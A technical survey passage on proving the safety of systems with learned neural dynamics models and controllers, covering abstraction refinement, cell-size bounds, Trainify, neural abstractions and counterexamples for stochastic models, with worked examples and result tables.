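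The calculation resembles the previous one but avoids the growing sum. Let zₖ be any state in the k-th cell cₖ of an abstract path. Since there is a transition from cₖ to cₖ₊₁, some state y in cₖ has its successor f(y) in cₖ₊₁. Then f(y) is within Lε of f(zₖ) and within ε of zₖ₊₁, so zₖ₊₁ is within (1 + L)ε of f(zₖ). The states zₖ therefore form a possible run of the network with a disturbance of up to (1 + L)ε at each step. If the network is safe under disturbances of size up to η, an abstraction with cells of diameter below η/(1 + L) is enough to prove it safe for all time.

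For L = 1.2 and η = 0.01, this means about 48,000 cells in the unit square and 2.3 × 10⁹ in the four-dimensional cube. The small network needs far fewer cells. It maps every state from 0 to 1.625 to a value of at most 1.5, so disturbances of 0.125 cannot push a run past 1.625. With L = 2, the cells can be 1/24 wide, so 72 equal cells between 0 and 3 prove safety without refinement.

The stacks of Siegelmann and Sontag have no such tolerance. They store memory in less and less significant digits of a number, so a disturbance of 4⁻ⁿ can corrupt everything beyond roughly the nth digit. In *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, Blanc and Bournez (2023) trace to this kind of sensitivity an informal conjecture that verification tools often finish in practice because real systems do not depend on infinite precision. They extend the decidability result from piecewise-linear maps to much more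 general systems.

The conjecture is plausible for learned dynamics models, which have prediction errors. A safety proof that fails when the next state shifts by a millionth is of little use for the environment. However, no algorithm can test robustness in every case. If a system is not robust for a given start state and target, the target is unreachable without disturbances but becomes reachable when arbitrarily small ones are allowed. A general test for robustness would therefore decide exact reachability, which is undecidable.

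Even when a system is robust, deciding reachability can take exponential time. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) shows that, under some further conditions, reachability is PSPACE-complete for systems that tolerate disturbances of 2⁻ᵖ, where p grows polynomially with the size of the input. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The grid can have exponentially many cells, but the algorithm needs to keep only a few in memory at once.

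### What local splitting can save

The cell counts above assume a uniform grid, but the loop can leave most of the space coarse. In the derivation, a cell of width εₖ at step k contributes εₖ·L^(T−k) to the final deviation, so with L = 1.2 and 20 steps, a cell at the start contributes 38 times as much as one of the same width at the end.

Adjusting the cell size along the path saves less than this factor suggests. Suppose the unit square or cube is divided into 21 regions of equal volume, and runs start in one and pass through a different one at each of the 20 steps. The best cell sizes then reduce the number of cells by only about 30%, in two dimensions or in four. Larger savings come from not splitting regions that no path to the unsafe states passes through. If the relevant paths cover a thousandth of the four-dimensional cube, the tool needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ small cells instead of 2.6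 × 10¹³. That is still too many to store on an ordinary computer, so local splitting extends the method by perhaps a few dimensions.

*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a counterexample-guided loop to build abstractions with an error limit that the user chooses separately for each part of the state space. These abstractions are approximate bisimulations, meaning that the abstract state can differ from the real one by up to the limit. A safety proof on the abstraction must therefore enlarge the unsafe set by that amount.

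Their simplest example is x′ = 2x on the interval from 1 to 16. With an error limit of 0.5 everywhere, the smallest abstraction has 32 states. If the limit rises from 0.5 at x = 1 to 3 at x = 13, eight states are enough. The map doubles every distance, but all runs leave the interval within five steps, so the errors have little time to grow.

The loop works at two levels:

1. A clustering algorithm chooses representative states from sampled transitions and assigns a cell to each.
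2. A solver enlarges each cell into a region, so that every sampled state in a region moves into the region of the next abstract state. The regions must respect the error limits.
3. An SMT solver searches the whole state space for a state that breaks this rule. If it finds one, the tool adds it to the samples and repeats step 2.
4. If no suitable regions exist, the tool splits the cell where the problem occurred and every cell that leads to it.

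Splitting the predecessors makes sense because the error at a cell includes error that the dynamics carry over from earlier cells. The classical rule splits only the failure cell.

Coppola and colleagues prove that a suitable abstraction exists if runs that start close together stay close, and if every run either approaches a stable equilibrium or leaves the region within a bounded time. Some non-contracting systems meet these conditions. However, their loop may not find the abstraction. Near an equilibrium, the tool needs regions that the dynamics map into themselves, and the loop may run forever if the shapes the tool can use do not include any.

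On one linear system, the method needed 171 abstract states and 17 seconds, compared with 400 states for a uniform grid based on a stability function. On another, an older method that approximates the dynamics locally by linear maps produced smaller abstractions at all three precisions tested. At the finest precision, the older method needed 491 states rather than 1,431, but took 148 seconds rather than 93. On a nonlinear system that is not contracting, refinement increased the number of states from 300 to 358. The first attempt took 69 seconds, while the repair took 21 because the tool recomputed only the cells it had split and those that follow them.

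These savings are modest, and every test system had two variables and known equations. Checking the regions takes most of the time and scales poorly with dimension. According to Coppola and colleagues, the SMT solver is usually quick only for polynomials of degree below four with fewer than about six to eight variables.

### Refinement against a uniform grid

Peper and colleagues tested on three systems whether refinement is worthwhile. The first is a stable linear system with two variables. The second is mountain car, in which a trained neural controller has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The third is the three-variable vehicle, or unicycle, which has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The score is the share of safe cells that the model checker can verify. A cell is safe if every run from it satisfies the whole requirement, and the researchers used a dense simulation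 to determine which cells are safe.

| System | Cells before and after | Enclosures | Share verified before and after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 10,000 → 11,500 | boxes | 0.931 → 0.945 | 113 min |
| Linear system | 10,000 → 11,500 | polytopes | 0.941 → 0.958 | 111 min |
| Mountain car | 400 → 6,500 | boxes | 0.081 → 0.430 | 77 min |
| Mountain car | 400 → 6,500 | polytopes | 0.081 → 0.422 | 149 min |
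| Unicycle | 8,000 → 15,000 | boxes | 0.094 → 0.045 | 34 min |
| Unicycle | 8,000 → 15,000 | polytopes | 0.094 → 0.093 | 89 min |

The final cell counts are approximate. Refinement clearly helped on mountain car, but a uniform grid helped more. With 10,000 equal cells and box enclosures, the verified share was 0.836, and building and checking the model took about a third of a second. The refined model had roughly two thirds as many cells and a verified share about half as large. On the unicycle, a uniform grid of 216,000 cells reached a verified share of 0.217 in under 17 seconds.

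The requirements partly explain this result. All three systems must eventually reach a goal, and the tool checks this from every cell, not just from a small start set. The loop repairs one counterexample at a time, whereas a finer grid improves all the cells at once. For a safety property with a small start set, most of the uniform grid would be wasted, so the result might differ.

### Self-loops

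Self-loops, which are transitions from a cell to itself, also affect requirements to reach a goal, because the abstract system can stay in such a cell forever and never reach the goal. They are harmless for a pure safety property, since staying in a safe cell doesn't violate it.

Many self-loops reflect the real dynamics rather than errors in the enclosure. Whenever the state moves by less than the width of its cell, some states remain in the cell for another step. Mountain car's position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, so 20 intervals are each 0.09 wide, while the car moves at most 0.07 per step. About 66% of the cells in this coarse grid had self-loops. With 100 intervals per variable, each position interval was 0.018 wide, and the proportion fell to 4%. The refinement loop reduced the proportion only to 20%.

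A self-loop on a cell can match a real one-step transition and still produce a spurious counterexample if no run stays in the cell forever. Splitting the cell removes the self-loop only when the pieces are small enough that every state leaves its piece in one step. Splitting can't remove the self-loop if the cell contains an equilibrium, because one of the pieces will still contain the equilibrium state, which never moves.

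Peper and colleagues also remove self-loops directly. They take the whole cell, enclose its image, keep the part inside the cell, and repeat with that part. If nothing eventually remains, every run leaves the cell, and the tool can delete the self-loop. The deletion is valid when the requirement does not depend on how many steps a run spends in a cell. On the 10,000-cell mountain-car grid with boxes, these deletions raised the share from 0.836 to 0.895. On the unicycle with polytopes and 216,000 cells, the share rose from 0.195 to 0.401, though the construction took almost 14 minutes. For such requirements, proving that runs leave a cell was a better use of time than splitting it.

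### Why the score can fall after refinement

The unicycle's score fell from 0.094 to 0.045, perhaps largely because the score gives every cell the same weight regardless of size. Refinement can therefore lower the score without losing any proofs. Suppose a model has 100 truly safe cells and the tool verifies 10 of them, for a score of 0.10. If the tool then splits each of the other 90 in half without verifying any of the pieces, the score falls to 10/190, or about 0.05, even though the verified region has not changed.

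On the unicycle, the total number of cells rose from 8,000 to about 15,000. If the proportion of truly safe cells stayed the same and the tool verified no new cells, the score would have fallen to 0.050. With polytopes, the score hardly changed, so the number of verified cells must have grown roughly in proportion to the number of safe cells.

The score can also rise without better proofs. A coarse cell that is only partly safe does not count as truly safe, but some of its pieces may count after a split. This also affects the mountain-car comparison, since the refined model has cells of different sizes and the uniform grid does not. Weighting each cell by its volume would remove most of the problem. The difference in running time, 77 minutes against less than a second, does not depend on the score.

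### From known equations to learned models

Peper et al. and Coppola et al. both use known equations for the dynamics. The mountain car example includes a trained network, but only as the controller. The running times in these papers therefore do not show how long refinement would take on a learned dynamics model, where each transition requires bounds on a network.

The termination conditions carry over because the calculations use only the Lipschitz constant, which is always finite for networks with ReLU or tanh neurons. Multiplying the layers' largest possible amplifications gives a valid upper bound on this constant, but the bound can be much too high. If a four-layer network has a true constant of 1.2 and the bound for each layer is 1.5, the product is about 5.1. Over 20 steps, the guaranteed cell size would shrink by a factor of about 7 × 10¹¹. A tool would therefore need local bounds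 for the calculation to be useful.

For models that predict from camera images, the size of the internal state is a bigger obstacle. Even with L = 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, a uniform grid over a state of 16 numbers between 0 and 1 would need 10³² cells. Local splitting could avoid most of these cells only if the relevant runs occupied a very small part of the space.

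## Can the network be trained or replaced so that refinement finishes sooner?

The methods so far change only the abstraction. An engineer who can also change the network can train a controller that takes the same action throughout each cell, replace complicated dynamics with a small network and a proved error bound, or train the dynamics model to be easier to enclose.

### Training a controller on the cells

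A neural controller is hard to abstract when it selects different actions within one cell. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, avoid this by never showing the controller the exact state. Its inputs are the lower and upper limits of the cell that contains the state, so a system with n variables needs 2n inputs. All states in a cell then get the same action. The loop has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into a coarse grid and train the controller on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the controller to earn a higher score, or reward.
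2. Build the abstract model. For each reachable cell, run the controller once to get its action. Find the smallest and largest next value of each variable, and add a transition to every cell that the resulting box overlaps.
3. Model-check the properties and stop if they all hold.
4. Otherwise, halve the cells where a property fails, but only along the variables that the property mentions. Resume training on the finer cells and return to step 2.

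In one example, a mountain-car cell has positions p from 0 to 0.2 and velocities v from 0 to 0.02, and the action is 0.001. The next position is p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p), which lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189. Jin and colleagues give −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which leaves out some real successors. This is probably a slip in the example, but a box that is too small can invalidate a proof. The tool computes its boxes with SciPy, whose numerical optimisers can stop at a local optimum, so the boxes are not guaranteed to contain every successor.

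When each cell has only one action, the controller can't make an abstract path false by selecting a different action from the one on the path. Such disagreements caused most of the refinements in one of Vinzent and colleagues' test problems. A path can still be false because the boxes are larger than the true images or because its steps do not form a single run.

Trainify splits the cells without replaying the counterexample to check whether the violation is real or spurious, which adds rounds. This is less wasteful than it would be with a fixed network, because smaller cells also let the controller vary its actions more, and further training may then remove a real violation. Jin and colleagues give no proof that the loop ends. It is also risky to split only along the property's variables. If the property is that the car eventually reaches the hilltop, Trainify splits only positions, although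 the car's success also depends on its velocity. The initial grid must therefore be fine enough in velocity.

### Results on six control tasks

The tasks were mountain car, a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a cart with a rotating arm (Tora), and two small nonlinear systems called B1 and B2. All have known equations. Trainify proved the required property in all 16 combinations of network and property. Jin and colleagues also trained ordinary controllers and checked them with the reachability tool Verisig 2.0, which proved the property in eight combinations, left two undecided and did not support the other six. Simulation found violations in three of the eight combinations that Verisig 2.0 did not prove.

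The table gives a selection of the results. The Trainify times are averages per round.

| Task | Hidden layers | Verification, Trainify | Verification, Verisig 2.0 | Reward, Trainify | Reward, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, reach hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 s | 45.5 s | −112 | −116 |
| Mountain car, reach hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29.1 s | 3,709 s | −110 | −111 |
| Pole on cart, stay upright | 3 × 64 | 3,266 s | not supported | 500 | 500 |
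| B1, reach target | 2 × 20 | 89.0 s | 4.6 s | −120 | −120 |
| B2, reach target | 2 × 20 | 1.2 s | undecided | −29 | −26 |
| Tora, stay in range | 3 × 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s | 50 | 50 |
| Tora, stay in range | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s | 50 | 50 |

Trainify's verification time hardly depends on the size of the network, because the tool runs the network only once per cell. Training took between 6 seconds and 13 minutes per round. Jin and colleagues do not report how many rounds or refinements each task needed, so the total time is unknown.

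The reward was higher with Trainify in four of the ten pairs of networks, equal in four and lower in two. Jin and colleagues call the differences negligible, but both losses were on B2 and were about 12%. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) criticise verification during training more generally as inefficient and suboptimal in both reward and property satisfaction, though they propose a competing framework.

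A later tool from the same group drops refinement and uses a fixed uniform grid. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) add a layer to the network that replaces each variable with the ends of its interval. The tool cuts the reachable set along the grid lines, runs the network once for each piece, and merges neighbouring results. On seven tasks, the extra layer lengthened training by less than eight seconds, and rewards were similar to those of ordinary networks.

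In their motivating example, an ordinary controller makes the bounds much looser. Another tool, Polar, encloses the controller and the dynamics with polynomials plus an error term. By the fourth step, the error term was ±4.47 for the controller and ±0.46 for the dynamics.

### Why the dynamics model cannot be constant on each cell

An engineer can accept any controller that does its job, but a dynamics model has to match the environment. If training made the model f constant on each cell, every cell would have exactly one successor and there would be no spurious counterexamples. But on the cell [1.5, 2), the next states of the small network range from 1.25 to 2.25, so any constant is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. The best constant is 1.75, and adding the error of ±0.5 gives the interval from 1.25 to 2.25 again, so the abstraction is no tighter than before.

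A Trainify controller can still help when the dynamics are learned, because the tool has to bound f(x, u) for only one action u per cell. The experiments did not test this combination.

### Replacing the dynamics with a small network

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022) replace the dynamics with something simpler and account for the error. They study differential equations in which the state x changes at rate f(x). They train a small ReLU network N and prove that it differs from f by at most ε everywhere in the region of interest. They then verify a system whose rate of change is N(x) + d, where d is a disturbance of size at most ε that can vary over time. Setting d = f(x) − N(x) at every moment reproduces the original system, so the new system includes every behaviour of the original, and a proof that the new system is safe also applies to the original.

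A learner and a certifier take turns:

1. The learner trains N on sampled states to minimise the squared error.
2. The certifier, an SMT solver called dReal, searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds ε.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it and some nearby states to the samples and continues training. If none exists, the bound is proved.

A counterexample in this loop is a single state where N is inaccurate. There is no path to replay, and the repair changes the network's weights instead of splitting a cell. The counterexample also doesn't depend on the safety property. If the later safety check fails, the violation may be spurious, and the engineer can try again with a smaller ε.

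For the safety check, the tool translates the network into a hybrid automaton, a machine with finitely many modes, each with its own differential equation and rules for switching to other modes. Each pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region where N is linear, and each region becomes a mode. The tool allows a switch between two modes if their regions share at least a corner. Training determines the partition that refinement would otherwise have to build.

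H neurons could give 2ᴴ on/off patterns, but most of these usually don't occur for any input. The small network from the worked example has two neurons but only three patterns, because the second neuron is never on when the first is off. The tool considers one neuron at a time and uses linear programming to discard impossible patterns. A network for a jet-engine model had 26 neurons, which could give 67 million patterns, but it had only eight modes.

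The reachability tool SpaceEx then checks the automaton. The table compares the total time with that of Flow\*, a tool that works on the original equations using high-order polynomials.

| System | Variables | Hidden neurons | Modes | Neural abstraction | Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 + 16 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 14 + 14 | 12 | 308 s | failed, 1,034 s |
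| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12 + 10 | 32 | 59 s | no result |

Flow\* needs finite slopes, but the last three systems contain square or cube roots, whose slope is infinite at zero. The advantage over Flow\* on these systems would not apply to a learned dynamics model with ReLU or tanh neurons, whose slopes are always finite. On the first three systems, certification took 80 to 90% of the running time. The final safety check never took more than six seconds.

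Abate and colleagues also compared their partitions with uniform triangular meshes. For the jet engine, a mesh of 32 triangles had an error bound of 0.33, while networks with an average of 27 regions had an average bound of 0.077. Part of the difference may arise because the mesh bound comes from a worst-case formula, while the solver checks the network's error directly.

### Precision against cost

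A less precise replacement can be easier to verify. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares networks that are constant on each region, linear on each region, or smooth. The table gives averages over ten runs. The error is the sum of the bounds for all variables, and the last column is the time taken to compute the states reachable within one second of simulated time.

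| System | Network | Error | Modes | Total time | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | constant | 1.97 | 73 | 33 s | 16 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | linear | 0.12 | 24 | 86 s | 4.4 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | smooth | 0.08 | 1 | 368 s | 266 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 232 s | 16 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | linear | 0.80 | 8 | 21 s | 0.1 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | smooth | 0.35 | 1 | 133 s | 30 s |
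| Neural differential equation | constant | 1.83 | 63 | 70 s | 1.6 s |
| Neural differential equation | linear | 0.20 | 6 | 18 s | 0.04 s |
| Neural differential equation | smooth | 0.20 | 1 | 127 s | 77 s |

The piecewise-constant networks were usually the least precise for their size. Their step functions have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train them. The search method used instead works poorly with four variables. For a six-variable water tank, Edwards and colleagues tried only piecewise-linear networks. The successful runs took seven minutes on average, and three others exceeded the 30-minute limit.

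The tool can also tighten the abstraction after certification by proving a smaller error bound for each mode separately, without adding any modes.

The neural differential equation is the closest of these systems to a learned dynamics model. It is a network with three hidden layers of tanh neurons, trained on data from a two-variable system to predict its rate of change. Flow\* took 205 seconds to compute its reachable states directly. The piecewise-linear replacement has five neurons and took 18 seconds, including training and certification. But an error of 0.20 in the rate of change can shift the state by about 0.20 in one second, or by more if the dynamics drive states apart. Edwards and colleagues specified no unsafe states, so it is unclear whether the faster result would be precise enough for a safety proof.

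### Certifying larger replacements

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) speeds up certification by replacing dReal with a refinement loop. Its tool divides the region into boxes and encloses f in each box between linear functions. A network verifier then looks for a state where N might be wrong by more than ε. If it finds one, the tool calculates the actual error there. If that error exceeds ε, the counterexample is real. Otherwise the linear bounds were too loose, and the tool splits the box.

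This method certified ten networks with three layers of 64 neurons in less than 95 seconds each, including one for a seven-variable spacecraft model. dReal exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of the ten.

Mathiesen and colleagues also applied the method to a learned dynamics model. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, and then trained a network with five layers of 128 neurons to imitate it. Checking an error bound of 0.6 took 89 hours on a desktop processor and required 3.5 million boxes. The smaller network may still be difficult to verify, because it has 640 hidden neurons and the networks that Abate and colleagues translated into hybrid automata had at most 28.

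Certification can also succeed on only part of the region. A network trained to predict 50 steps of another system had a mean squared error of 0.002, but the tool found 29 counterexamples with errors above 0.1. It certified the bound of 0.1 on 99.03% of the region. A safety proof can use this bound as long as it also shows that no run enters the uncertified part.

### Training for tighter bounds

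How loose an enclosure is depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x both equal the absolute value of x, but on [−1, 1], interval arithmetic encloses the first in [0, 2] and the second in [−1, 3]. Training can therefore sometimes tighten the bounds without changing any prediction.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) trains dynamics models with a penalty on the width of their enclosures over several steps. The bound calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce prediction error and enclosure width together. Long horizons can make early training unstable, so training starts with one-step predictions and gradually adds steps.

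Shen and Chou tested models of a quadrotor and of a robot pushing a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random start sets. The penalty made the enclosures substantially tighter and reduced prediction accuracy only slightly. For the quadrotor model, the median enclosure had 1.3 times the volume estimated by dense sampling, and 1.9 times when the horizon was five times as long. Tighter enclosures should mean fewer false transitions, but they did not build a finite abstraction or measure how many refinements this would save.

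*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) takes a similar approach to controllers for a quadrotor and a unicycle. Verification runs throughout training, so that a fast but loose method can check the finished controller while it operates.

Another approach is to reduce the number of neurons that switch within a cell. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calls a ReLU neuron stable if its input cannot cross zero on the set under study. Each unstable neuron doubles the worst-case search, so stabilising ten neurons reduces it by a factor of 1,024. *Clip-and-Verify* stabilises neurons by tightening their input ranges during verification. Training could also reduce switching by penalising neurons that switch within typical cells. But if no neuron ever switched, the model would be linear and could not represent nonlinear dynamics.

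### The cost of a smoother model

Training can also limit the Lipschitz constant, which reduces the number of cells needed for a proof. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, according to *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (2026). Engineers therefore usually limit the norm of each weight matrix to 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1. The paper proves that such networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired on a bounded region.

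In principle, this restriction therefore need not reduce accuracy if the environment itself has a constant of at most 1. But the result depends on the distance measure. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, as in the earlier calculation of cell sizes, these networks cannot approximate some functions. The theorem also does not show that training will find a good approximation.

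The cost is greater if the environment drives states apart. Suppose the small network f from the worked example is the environment, and a smoother model g has to imitate it with slopes of at most 1. Between 1.5 and 2, f rises by 1 while g can rise by only 0.5, so g must be wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere. The following model achieves this error for all states up to 2:

- from 0 to 1, g(x) = 1 + 0.5x;
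- from 1 to 1.5, g(x) = 1.5;
- above 1.5, g(x) = x.

Under g, a run from 1.9 stays at 1.9, but under f it reaches the unsafe value 4.15 in four steps. A verifier would therefore prove g safe from a start state that is unsafe in the environment. Adding the error bound of 0.25 to g prevents this mistake but also makes the original start set look unsafe. A run from 0 can now go through 1.25, 1.75 and 2 and keep climbing, which no run of f from that set does.

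### Proofs after the weights change

A proof for the old weights does not automatically apply to the new ones, so Trainify rebuilds its abstract model after each round of training. In Abate and colleagues' loop, old counterexamples remain useful as training samples because f has not changed, but the certifier has to search the whole region again.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) describes a method that verifies a controller for some of the start states, saves it, and then trains another for the rest. Later training cannot invalidate the proof for the saved controller, because that controller's weights and the dynamics model stay fixed. The method also reuses information from earlier verification rounds.

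A proof can still hold after a small change to the dynamics model if the proof has some slack. In the one-split proof for the small network, states in [1, 1.6875) have successors below 1.625, leaving a gap of 0.0625 below the upper limit of 1.6875. If retraining changes the output by at most 0.0625 for every state in [0, 1.6875), runs from the start set still cannot leave that range, and the proof holds.

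The tool would have to prove this limit for the whole range, not just for sampled states. Mathiesen and colleagues needed 89 hours for the same kind of comparison between two networks on the Lorenz model, so repeating the safety proof may sometimes be faster.

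## What counts as a counterexample when the learned model is stochastic?

A stochastic learned model returns a probability distribution over next states, so even a well-designed system has some chance of failing. Requirements therefore limit the probability of failure, for example to at most 0.1. One failing path usually cannot refute such a requirement, because its own probability, say 0.06, is below the limit. A counterexample is instead a set of failing paths whose total probability exceeds the limit.

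The abstractions in this section are Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. A strategy selects the actions, and fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The requirement holds if the probability of failure stays within the limit under every strategy.

Grouping states into cells adds choices. If two states in a cell have different distributions, the abstract model can use either distribution each time it visits the cell. Abstraction can therefore turn even a model without actions into an MDP. The highest failure probability in the abstract model is an upper bound on the true one.

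Suppose a model checker finds a strategy under which an abstract model can fail along exactly three paths. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

| Path | Steps | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → p → failure | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| start → q → failure | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| start → r → failure | 0.04 × 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

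The total of 0.13 exceeds the limit of 0.1, and the paths through p and q are enough to show it. If replay shows that no run of the system can follow the path through q, at most 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08 remains. This is within the limit, so the counterexample is spurious. A different strategy might still exceed the limit, so the tool has to refine the abstraction and check it again.

### Finding and replaying the paths

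A tool should list the most probable paths first to keep the evidence short. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, showed that finding the most probable failing path in a Markov chain is a shortest-path problem. If a step with probability p has length −ln p, multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding lengths. The three paths above have lengths 2.81, 3.00 and 3.91. Algorithms that find the k shortest paths give the smallest set whose total probability exceeds the limit.

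Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, built a refinement loop on this idea. It works on programs whose commands have a few possible outcomes with fixed probabilities, such as "move forward with probability 0.9, otherwise stay". The variables can have infinitely many values. When the abstract model violates the limit, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. Take a start cell and a strategy for which the failure probability is too high.
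2. List the failing paths under this strategy, most probable first, until their total exceeds the limit.
3. For each path, compute its weakest precondition, which here describes the start states from which the program can follow the whole path.
4. Find the start state from which the paths that the program can follow have the highest total probability.

Step 4 is necessary because a run has only one start state. Suppose the program can follow the path through p only if x starts below 0.4, and the path through q only if x starts above 0.6. No start state allows both paths, so their probabilities cannot be added. The highest total probability for any start state is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, so the counterexample is spurious even though both listed paths are real. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang use a weighted MAX-SMT solver for this step. It weights each path's precondition by the path's probability and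 looks for a state that satisfies preconditions with the greatest total weight.

Let t be the total failure probability under the abstract strategy, e the total of the listed paths, and r the total found in step 4. The counterexample is real if r exceeds the limit. It is spurious if t − e + r does not exceed the limit, because the total would then be within the limit even if all the unlisted paths were real. In the original example, t = 0.13, e = 0.11 and r = 0.06, so t − e + r = 0.08.

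The test can also be inconclusive. With a limit of 0.07, the confirmed probability of 0.06 is too low to prove a violation, and the possible total of 0.08 is too high to rule one out. The tool can then replay the path through r. If that path is real and shares a start state with the path through p, the total is 0.08 and the violation is real. If not, the total is at most 0.06. Larger models may have many more paths to try, and Hermanns and colleagues use a heuristic to decide whether to list more paths or refine.

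The tool refines the abstraction by using interpolation to extract new predicates from the proof that a spurious path is infeasible.

The fixed probabilities simplify replay because every run that follows an abstract path has the same probability as the path itself. But in a network with Gaussian noise, two states in the same cell can move to the next cell with different probabilities, so checking whether a path is possible is not enough.

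### When a list of paths is not enough

Loops can make the list of paths very long. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.01 in each round and otherwise starts another round. It is certain to fail eventually, but failure in each round is a separate path. It takes 69 paths to show that the failure probability exceeds 0.5, and 459 to show that it exceeds 0.99. No finite list can refute the claim that the probability is less than 1.

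Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define a counterexample as a smaller MDP that violates the requirement on its own, together with a record of which abstract state each of its states represents. For the system above, this smaller MDP consists of one loop and an exit to failure.

For an ordinary limit on the probability of failure, the sub-model can be a Markov chain, because one fixed strategy is enough to show the violation. For some other requirements, showing a violation takes more than one strategy. Suppose one action leads to outcome A with probability 3/4 and outcome B with probability 1/4, and another action reverses these numbers. The requirement is that either A has a probability below 3/4 under every strategy, or B does. This is false, because each outcome reaches 3/4 under some strategy.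 No single strategy brings both outcomes to 3/4, since the two probabilities would add up to 1.5, so the counterexample has to contain both actions.

Finding the smallest sub-model that violates the requirement is NP-complete, and Chadha and Viswanathan show that a fast algorithm is unlikely even to approximate it closely. They use a minimal one instead, from which nothing can be removed without losing the violation. The tool tries deleting each transition in turn and keeps the deletion if the remaining model still violates the requirement.

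The result depends on the order in which the tool tries deleting paths. In the three-path example, suppose the limit is 0.05 and the tool tries the path through p first. The other two paths total 0.07, which still exceeds the limit, so the tool deletes that path. Neither remaining path exceeds 0.05 alone, so the tool keeps both, even though the path through p, with a probability of 0.06, would have been enough by itself.

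### Why several cells may need splitting

Each step of a counterexample leads to one cell in a non-probabilistic system, but one action in an MDP can lead to several, and the error may lie in how the abstraction combines them. Suppose the start state s has two actions. Cell b contains the states b₁ and b₂, and cell c contains c₁ and c₂. Of these four states, only b₂ and c₂ lead to failure, both with certainty.

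| Action at s | Next state in b (probability 0.5) | Next state in c (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b₁, safe | c₂, fails |
| 2 | b₂, fails | c₁, safe |

The true failure probability is 0.5 under either action. In the abstraction, both actions lead to cells b and c with equal probability, and each cell contains a state that fails. The abstract failure probability is therefore 1, which exceeds a limit of 0.5. The counterexample is the sub-model in which s leads to b and c, and both cells lead to failure.

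Chadha and Viswanathan's validity check first matches each cell in the counterexample to all the states it contains. It then removes any state that cannot reproduce the counterexample's next step. To reproduce it, a state needs an action for every distribution the counterexample uses at that cell, and the action must give the states still matched in each next cell at least as much probability as the distribution gives that cell. The check repeats this until nothing changes. The counterexample is spurious if a cell has no matched states left or if the start state has been removed. Otherwise it is real.

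In the example, the check removes b₁ and c₁ because they do not fail. The start state s now needs an action that leads to b₂ and c₂ with probability 0.5 each. Action 1 never leads to b₂, and action 2 never leads to c₂, so the check removes s and the counterexample is spurious.

Splitting only b leaves the abstract failure probability at 1, because action 2 still leads to b₂, which fails, and to the unsplit cell c, which can also fail in the abstraction. Splitting only c also leaves it at 1, for the same reason with action 1. After splitting both cells, the abstraction gives the true value of 0.5.

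Chadha and Viswanathan's refinement therefore splits every cell that the unmatched distribution leads to, separating the matched states from the rest. It may also split the cell where the check failed. When the counterexample contains loops, the check can visit a cell several times, and some of the cell's states may have dropped out on earlier visits.

As in the non-probabilistic loop, a refinement may leave a similar counterexample behind. Chadha and Viswanathan prove that each refinement rules out at least one way of matching the counterexample to the new abstract states. They also prove that each refinement makes the partition finer, so the loop terminates if the system is finite.

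The method was not implemented. Its validity check goes through states one at a time, and the check's running time can grow with the square of the number of states times the square of the number of transitions. For a learned dynamics model with real-valued states, a tool would have to represent the matched states as sets and calculate the probability the model assigns to each set.

### Bounding the probability from both sides

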